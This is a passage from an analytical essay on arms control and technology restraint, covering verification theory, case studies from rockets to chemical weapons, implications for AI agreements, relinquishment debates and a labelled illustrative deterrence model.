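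Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by whether the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, whether makers develop them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish because of its heavy guns and armour, which a shipyard could not quickly add to a freighter. Vaynman and Volpe judge integration by a technology's range of uses and by how cheaply people can make more of it.

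Suppose two countries agreed to limit armed drones, and inspectors visited a factory that made civilian ones. They might confirm that it was not secretly making armed models. But they could also learn how the host country builds its surveillance drones, how many drones it could produce in wartime, where to bomb or sabotage that production, and how its companies design their best commercial products.

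The two properties together give four predictions, which assume that everything else is equal.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects, because checking is easy and exposes little | Modest prospects, with governments watching from outside or restricting what inspectors see |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities | Worst prospects, because checking needs inspections that governments will refuse |

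Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination a "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside this zone because it has few uses, so inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no danger to the rest of their defences.

### What the study found

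The study covers 24 technologies that countries have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of them changed so much that Vaynman and Volpe divided each one's history into two periods, which makes 29 episodes in total. They wrote a case study of each technology, rated its distinguishability and integration, and examined treaties, failed talks and government records. They concluded that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it.

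| Type of technology | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 2 | 2 | Early satellites, long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, later satellites, modern biology |

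The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Governments seem to protect their secrets in agreements on warships and other conventional weapons by limiting inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. A 1990 treaty on tanks, aircraft and other forces in Europe allowed inspectors but restricted when and where they could go. When the United States and the Soviet Union abolished their medium-range missiles in 1987, they accepted very intrusive inspections that would end after a set period.

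### Rockets and satellites

Battleships and cyber weapons differ in so many ways that comparing them proves little. The study's best evidence comes from technologies that changed category, because the same two governments negotiated before and after the change.

In the 1950s and early 1960s, both superpowers launched spacecraft on converted missiles. A Soviet R-7 carried Sputnik, the first satellite, and U.S. Atlas missiles put the first Americans into orbit. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers. A country could have turned a stock of space rockets into missiles, so the Americans wanted inspectors to monitor the production of both and examine space rockets before launch. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and the talks failed.

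In 1962 American intelligence analysts wrote that the Soviet space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities", but by 1971 they could easily tell missiles from space rockets. By then crews kept missiles in hardened underground silos, ready to fire at short notice, while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites after days of preparation. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed limits on missiles in 1972 and 1979.

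Spy satellites also improved over this period, and the new silos would have been little help to analysts without photographs of them. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 analysis emphasised differences between the rockets themselves. The politics had changed too. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in their case notes that in 1964 the Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up, so it had reason to reject any freeze. The Americans might not have carried out their own proposal either. Officials privately decided against opening some production plants because inspectors might learn about American warheads. Under the theory, a technology with so few uses should have raised less worry about secrets.

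The purpose of a satellite became harder to identify over time. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American analysts could usually work out what a Soviet satellite was for from its orbit and radio signals. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for inspections. US officials were confident they would notice a large deployment, and they saw little reason for either side to cheat, since missiles could deliver the same warheads more cheaply.

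From the 1970s, spacecraft could do much more. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also get close enough to destroy it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for communications, navigation and mapping. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American space shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless.

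In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other purposes could attack satellites. It added that letting Soviet inspectors examine American space systems could create "an unacceptable risk" of exposing secrets. Talks in the late 1980s also failed.

Politics is a less likely explanation here than in the rocket case. The superpowers signed missile limits in June 1979 while the anti-satellite talks were stalling, and they agreed on missile inspections in 1987 while again failing to agree on anti-satellite weapons. But the Reagan administration was planning missile defences in space and wanted an anti-satellite weapon, which it tested successfully in 1985. A government that does not want a ban has a reason to stress how hard the ban would be to check. The talks under President Carter are better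 evidence, because his administration had set out to get a verifiable ban.

More recently, drones became harder to control as their civilian uses spread. In 1987, when hardly anyone but armed forces used drones, a group of governments agreed to restrict exports of missiles and large drones. The United States issued its first commercial drone licence in 2006, and cheap models spread to farming, construction and many other industries. By 2012 the export limits covered only 7 per cent of drone systems, according to Vaynman and Volpe, and governments had agreed on no new limits.

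### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has intrusive inspections, even though chemistry looks hard to inspect. Chemical companies supply almost every other industry, and many of their plants can make a range of products. Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018) points out that most toxic chemicals are potentially dual-use. For example, manufacturers use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics.

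The treaty bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. It defines them mainly by purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. Water companies can therefore use chlorine to kill germs, but the same gas is a weapon if someone releases it to hurt people. The treaty also has three lists of chemicals that help inspectors decide where to look:

- Schedule 1: substances with very few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin.
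- Schedule 2: substances that industry uses in modest amounts but that could help someone make a weapon.
- Schedule 3: substances that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene.

Members must declare their weapons and the relevant factories. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then check the declarations. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not. The host may lock up documents and cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, a compromise known as managed access.

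Vaynman and Volpe attribute the inspections partly to the narrow military role of chemical weapons. Armed forces kept them in specialised units, so inspectors would learn little about other weapons. Companies worried more because inspectors might discover their trade secrets. But many chemical plants already had to admit government inspectors, and by the 1990s much of the industry's technology was old and widely known. Company representatives also helped design procedures to protect their remaining secrets. Biotechnology companies, which had newer discoveries to protect, strongly opposed similar inspections for biological weapons.

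Under the treaty, members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, the last of them in the United States in 2023. But the treaty has not prevented every attack. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018. The treaty's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place, so managed access at a suspected secret site is still untested.

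### How strong the evidence is

The chemical case also exposes a weakness in the study. Vaynman and Volpe rate both chemistry and modern biology as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with the two kinds of use hard to tell apart. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry among the technologies that governments can inspect, based on whether military or commercial worries had mattered more in each negotiation. Their explanation is plausible but circular, because it uses the negotiations to classify the technologies and then uses the classification to explain the negotiations.

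Reclassifying one technology matters because the evidence about integration is thin. All 18 episodes in which a technology's uses were easy to tell apart produced an agreement, compared with only four of the 11 in which they were hard to tell apart. Among those 11, there were agreements in three of the six with few uses and one of the five with many. If chemistry were moved to the group with many uses, the dead zone, the figures would be two of five and two of six, which is hardly a difference.

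Vaynman and Volpe care less about this count than about the problems negotiators faced and the kind of agreement they reached. But their standard for these is loose, because it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against their argument. For technologies that are hard to distinguish and have few uses, they count three very different results as strong support: the nuclear treaty with its inspections, a 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons that had no inspections, and the failed missile freeze.

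The study treats biology as widely integrated from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, but by its own account commercial uses took off only after the gene-splicing experiments of 1973. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, so its negotiators may have been dealing with a technology that still had few uses. In that case, the theory would have predicted an agreement with inspections.

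Vaynman and Volpe made all the ratings themselves, knowing how each negotiation had ended. They published their reasoning, which makes questionable judgements easy to find. One concerns motor vehicles, a category that includes pickup trucks with machine guns on the back. No treaty limits these, and the case notes mention no attempt to negotiate one, yet the study counts them as strong support. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles have no agreements either, but the study rates them as neutral because governments had other reasons not to want limits. Governments could also have had other reasons not to want limits on pickup trucks.

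The other three neutral episodes involve limits that victors imposed on defeated countries. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to monitor about 7,000 German factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. One firm produced artillery while claiming to do railway work. Germany had to accept repeated surprise visits because it had lost the war. A victor can therefore impose inspections despite the disclosure problem, though Vaynman and Volpe set such political factors aside to isolate the effect of technology.

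They also leave out technologies that are not weapons in themselves, such as components (microprocessors), enabling technologies (electricity), support technologies (cryptography), and manufacturing methods. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of these would fall into the dead zone and that no international agreements limit them. Including them would unfairly favor the theory, because governments had little to gain from limiting them in the first place.

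This is a careful choice, but the claim about agreements is doubtful. The Wassenaar Arrangement set international limits on encryption exports, and the study counts the Arrangement's limits on drones as an arms control agreement. A wider sample might therefore have included some evidence against the theory.

### What the theory implies for AI

The study's best-known forecast, that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", extends its theory beyond its data, which exclude enabling technologies. The study describes AI as "an enabling technology for numerous other capabilities". Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to look like civilian AI from the outside, so inspectors would need access to the inner workings of each system. They expect governments to refuse because the inspectors might learn about many other weapons and commercial products.

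The reasoning is still convincing for a rule that bans military AI and leaves civilian AI alone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also describes such a rule as extremely difficult, and adds that economic competition would drive AI development even if governments overcame their military rivalry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors in other fields rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, but nobody has an equally accepted way to detect a dangerous AI system before it does harm.

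The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put the same limits on all large-scale training, so inspectors would not have to separate military models from civilian ones. Scher and colleagues expect large data centres to be easy to find, because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Cyber weapons are much easier to hide. Brown and Friedman, writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, observe that an advanced cyber warfare base could look like a college dormitory.

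Finding the large data centres would not be enough against a government determined to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that such a government might spend billions of dollars on a secret project and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks.

Protecting trade secrets may be the harder problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues regard the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding controls on AI. But chemical companies could accept inspectors partly because competitors already knew much of their technology. AI companies compete by developing new methods, and an inspector who checks how they use their chips might learn some of them. A version of managed access could help if inspectors could measure how much computation a company does without seeing its code or data.

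"Insurmountable" is therefore too strong for AI as a whole, though it may be right for limits on military software. Governments enforcing limits on large-scale training would have something physical to inspect, but they would still have to protect secrets at the inspected sites and restrict civilian work as well.

### Rules about behaviour

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments that cannot check who has a capability should regulate its use instead. Other countries can often see the effects of an action without inspecting anyone's laboratories. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession.

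The same approach may work better for anti-satellite weapons than the bans that failed in the Cold War. In 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles by destroying satellites, and urged other countries to do the same. These tests scatter debris that several countries can track from the ground, so nobody has to examine a spacecraft to detect a violation. Countries that make this promise can still build and keep the weapons.

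Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the main drawback, which is that other countries can respond only after the damage is done. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, although both had already joined the Geneva Protocol. Neither suffered a penalty severe enough to make it stop.

A rule about behaviour also helps only if others can tell who broke it. Victims of a cyberattack often cannot prove which government was responsible, and AI could make such attacks more common. In 2021, UN members agreed on norms against some state cyberattacks, but the norms are not binding and include no way to check compliance.

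Some important behaviour also cannot be seen until it is too late. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can tell from outside whether the other is keeping the agreement. The approach is weaker still against the danger that an AI system escapes human control, because punishing the government or company responsible would not restore control.

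## Stopping a field compared with steering particular innovations

Rules about behaviour leave the technology in place. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in a magazine essay that some technologies are too dangerous to develop at all.

### How much to give up: Joy and Kurzweil

Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) because each might produce something that copies itself, so a single accident could spread without limit. He also expected these technologies to be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments had built the bomb in their own laboratories from scarce materials, but companies would develop the new technologies for profit, and anyone could copy the knowledge.

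Joy considered defences and rejected them. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the natural world that would destroy runaway machines. Joy thought it might malfunction and attack living things instead. He concluded that the remaining option was relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

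Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. This precedent was weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union had broken the treaty that followed. He recognized that a ban is harder to check the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to these dangers and shared his concern, but disagreed with his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepts giving up particular innovations within a field, but not whole fields or all technology. He argues that nobody could stop nanotechnology, because it results from countless separate efforts to make things smaller. Giving up biotechnology would mean telling cancer patients that their treatments will never come. A broad ban would also drive the work underground, leaving "less stable, less responsible practitioners" with a monopoly on it.

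Kurzweil gives two examples of what he calls fine-grained relinquishment. The first is a proposal by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists never build anything able to copy itself in the natural environment. The second is a rule that would ban self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. In a design by Ralph Merkle, each machine would need instructions from a secure central server, so one that escaped could not copy itself.

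Kurzweil says he and Joy disagree only about the "granularity" of relinquishment. They may have disagreed even less than that, because Joy never specified which knowledge people should stop seeking, and Kurzweil took him to mean entire fields.

The claim that bans drive work underground is only partly right, because bans also reduce open research. Sandberg points out that researchers usually work in the open and want grants and prestige, so bans affect them more than they affect criminals. After decades of drug prohibition, people still make and use illegal drugs almost everywhere, and producers invent new ones to get around the law, but scientific research on these drugs fell drastically.

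That is a bad result for a ban meant to keep a product from its users, but it would be a good one for a ban on a technology that only well-equipped scientists could create, such as a mirror bacterium. Most underground work would lack money, equipment and skilled staff, although Kurzweil expects it to continue "unimpeded". Biopreparat had all three because a superpower paid for it.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

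In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a little smuggling does little damage, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild.

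People can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, governments could promote vaccines and sensors while delaying the spread of biological weapons.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, argues that Bostrom is too dismissive of bans, because a ban, like the locks on a house, can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people.

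Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into advice for funders and regulators, and published a revised version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They describe three kinds of protective technology, which Sandberg, one of the co-authors, illustrates in his own chapter:

- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with code locks to prevent unauthorised use.
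- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source, as seat belts and airbags do in cars.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

Solar power is the best evidence that people can speed up a protective technology on purpose. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. Ten doublings cut the price to $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, of its original level. Buyers who paid for expensive early panels made cheap ones available sooner. Nuclear power became more expensive when construction slowed and builders stopped learning.

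Speeding up good work also needs less agreement than stopping bad work. Suppose that 20 laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is worth doing. The chance that at least one goes ahead is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. Bostrom, Sandberg and a colleague named this problem the unilateralist's curse. The same arithmetic helps a protective project, because if 20 funders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of supporting it, the chance that at least one will is also about 64 per cent. Laboratories can reduce the risk that someone runs the dangerous experiment by sharing their warnings.

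Slowing the dangerous technology is the harder half of the strategy. In a passage quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, Sandbrink and colleagues concede that delay may be difficult unless one developer, or a few that coordinate, lead the field. Even with so few developers, delay may fail. In 1939 only two groups were trying to count the neutrons from fission, and Szilard's plan still failed because of one refusal.

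Some proposals would slow a technology's spread without choosing between its uses. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Expanding it slowly gives regulators time to learn whether it is harmful and to make it safe. In the model, making the technology safe gets no easier as it grows, and may get harder. Amodei's proposed wait between AI models follows similar reasoning.

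Others put most of their hope in defence. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for accelerating technology in general but favouring the kinds that help people defend themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on this, because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Some future technologies may be much easier to attack with than to defend against, and threats of retaliation don't deter a suicidal terrorist. These are good reasons not to depend on defence alone, but they aren't reasons to avoid building defences that work.

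### Telling protective work from dangerous work

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to forgo. He observed that people cannot settle whether even inventions more than 50 years old, such as cars, have been good for society on balance (the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*). This is a strong objection to closing a field, which requires judging everything the field might produce, but a much weaker one to a narrow limit. Lawmakers could require seat belts without first deciding whether cars were good for society.

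Judgements about particular innovations can also be wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used it in designing a stealth bomber.

Nielsen adds examples of technologies that could either protect or threaten people. A missile shield would save lives in an attack, but it might also make its owner more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine could help an aggressor who vaccinated their own side before spreading a disease, although Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly beneficial overall.

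Judgements about which technologies to promote can quickly become outdated. In 2002, for example, Bostrom recommended promoting surveillance and superintelligence because they could reduce many other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would now recommend promoting superintelligence, and many have since called for it to be prohibited.

Sandberg expects prediction to be easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe the effects. Making a dangerous virus more transmissible meets the first condition, since the danger is the purpose of the experiment. General-purpose technologies are much harder to judge because they have many indirect effects.

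Protective research can also spread dangerous knowledge. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) warns that some studies meant to help vaccine developers keep up with a changing virus could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many scientists posted papers online before any journal had reviewed them, which removed one chance to withhold risky details. According to an index cited in the paper, only 1 per cent of countries had adequate reviews for research on especially dangerous pathogens.

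Advocates of steering would not stop protective research, but would choose safer ways of doing it, such as monitoring people for new infections instead of collecting and studying huge numbers of animal viruses. A funder can't simply divide projects into protective and dangerous ones and pay for the first group, because a project can be both. The scientists who made bird flu spread between ferrets said they were helping the world prepare for a pandemic.

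### The eight cases side by side

The table lists the main limit in each case. Nuclear fission has two rows, and so does weather and climate modification, because people tried both a broad limit and a narrow one in each field.

| Case | Target of the limit | Field or part | Scarce input | Means of checking | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission: US monopoly | Private ownership of nuclear material and plants | Nearly the whole field, but only for private firms | Uranium and plutonium | State ownership | 1946 to 1954 | Little private work, while the Soviet Union and Britain built bombs |
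| Nuclear fission: 1968 treaty | Bombs in countries without them | Part | Enriched uranium and plutonium | International inspections | Since 1970 | Most weapons programmes ended, but nine states have bombs |
| Recombinant DNA | Two types of experiment, then work without set precautions | Part | Federal grants, from 1976 | Publication, then local committees | Seven months, then several years of strict rules | Good compliance and a delay of perhaps two or three years at most |
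| Biological weapons | Hostile development and stockpiling | Part | None | Only unchecked declarations | Since 1975 | Few suspected programmes now, but a huge Soviet one until about 1992 |
| Enhanced pathogens | US funding for some work on three groups of viruses | Part | Federal grants | Review by funding agencies | 2014 to 2017 | 21 projects stopped, ten of them later exempted |
| Mirror bacteria | Creation of a complete mirror organism | Part | None yet | Only funders' rules | Since 2024 | No known attempts, but nobody could succeed yet |
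| Cryptography | Exports of strong encryption | Part | None | Export licences | About 50 years, mostly ending in 2000 | Delay of about five years for ordinary web users |
| Weather modification | Hostile use | Part | None | None | Since 1978 | Little sacrifice, because armies had little use for it |
| Solar geoengineering | Outdoor experiments and, informally, research in general | Most of the field | Launch sites and research money | Public attention | Decades, but weaker since about 2022 | Few outdoor experiments, but growing investment |
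| Artificial intelligence | Sales of advanced chips to China | Part | Advanced chips | Export licences | Since 2022 | Chinese models about seven months behind, despite smuggling |

Eight of the ten limits covered only part of a field. The other two were broad but had large gaps. The American nuclear monopoly restricted private firms in one country while the government expanded its own nuclear work. Opponents of solar geoengineering relied mostly on disapproval rather than law. AI Impacts' *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* judged that scientists and activists had "effectively prevented" this research, but investors and public funders have since put substantial money into it.

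The record contains no case in which governments closed a whole field worldwide, so we can't use it to judge whether such a ban would hold. The absence suggests that governments find field-wide bans unattractive, but the evidence is weak, partly because the record covers only a selection of cases and partly because "field" is a vague term. For example, a ban on mirror bacteria would be a narrow limit on synthetic biology, but it would end mirror life as a field.

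The narrow limits had very different results. Biologists almost certainly kept to the 1974 moratorium, while the Soviet Union broke the treaty on biological weapons for most of two decades. Control over scarce inputs explains some of the variation. Governments that controlled enriched uranium, grants or chips had at least some effect, whereas foreign programmers could write encryption software without American help.

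Demand matters at least as much. The limits on mirror bacteria and weather weapons seem to have held without any scarce input to control, because hardly anyone wanted to break them. Maas thinks a country or company is more likely to hold back on its own when development is long, uncertain and unprofitable until the end, when one institution controls the work, or when the public dislikes it. Mirror bacteria fit the first description well, but AI companies can sell each model while developing the next.

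Nobody can isolate the effect of breadth from ten rows that differ in at least five important ways. The durations are especially hard to compare, since a moratorium that ends on schedule hasn't failed. Even limits that look alike differ in who imposed them. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015) calls the 2014 pause on virus research a "kind of" Asilomar, but the government imposed the pause, while scientists proposed the 1974 moratorium themselves.

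The best evidence about the breadth of restrictions comes from American rules on pathogen research, because the same government used the same tool twice. The 2025 suspension was much broader than the 2014 pause, and it delayed tuberculosis research that the pause would not have covered. The harm from the broader rule is therefore fairly clear, but its benefit is uncertain because nobody has shown how many dangerous projects it stopped that a narrower rule would have missed.

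### An invented example of the trade-off

The cases can't isolate the effect of a ban's breadth, but made-up numbers can help illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a laboratory could gain 20 by secretly doing forbidden work. If inspectors catch it, it pays a fine of 40 but keeps the gain. A government can ban the whole field or only the dangerous work within it.

| | Field-wide ban | Narrow ban |
|---|---|---|
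| Chance of catching a cheater | 90% | 30% |
| Expected fine | 36 | 12 |
| Cheater's expected profit | −16 | 8 |
| Benefits that society forgoes | 100 | 5 |

Inspectors catch more cheaters under the field-wide ban because any work in the field is a violation. Under the narrow ban, they also have to find out what the work is for. As a result, only the field-wide ban deters the laboratory.

If inspectors catch a cheater with probability $p$ and the fine is $f$, cheating is profitable whenever the gain of 20 exceeds the expected fine, $pf$. With a fine of 40, the narrow ban deters cheating only if the chance of detection exceeds 50 per cent. If that chance stays at 30 per cent, the fine must exceed $20/0.3$, or about 67.

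Deterrence alone doesn't make the field-wide ban the better choice. That ban is worth having only if it prevents harm worth more than 100. With good enough detection, the narrow ban would prevent the same harm for 5, so society could spend up to 95 on better inspections and still be better off. Raising the fine might be cheaper, but it would work only if someone could collect the fine. The Soviet Union, for example, could have vetoed any UN Security Council penalty for its biological weapons.

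Neither ban deters a cheater who expects a large enough gain. The field-wide ban deters only those who expect to gain less than 36, so a government that valued a weapon at 50 would ignore it.

The narrow ban is harder to enforce if harmless and dangerous work look the same. Detection might then fall from 30 to 10 per cent, and the fine would have to exceed 200. The government could instead forbid the harmless work that looks suspicious, but each addition would raise the cost of the narrow ban from 5 towards 100.

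A field-wide ban avoids the problem of telling uses apart, but it stops the good uses as well. It also gives people with harmless purposes a reason to cheat, so inspectors would have many more people to watch. If the technology is both widely used and hard to distinguish, Vaynman and Volpe would expect governments to refuse close inspections for fear of exposing other secrets. Detection under the field-wide ban could then fall too. If it fell below 50 per cent, that ban would no longer deter the laboratory either, and society would still lose 100.
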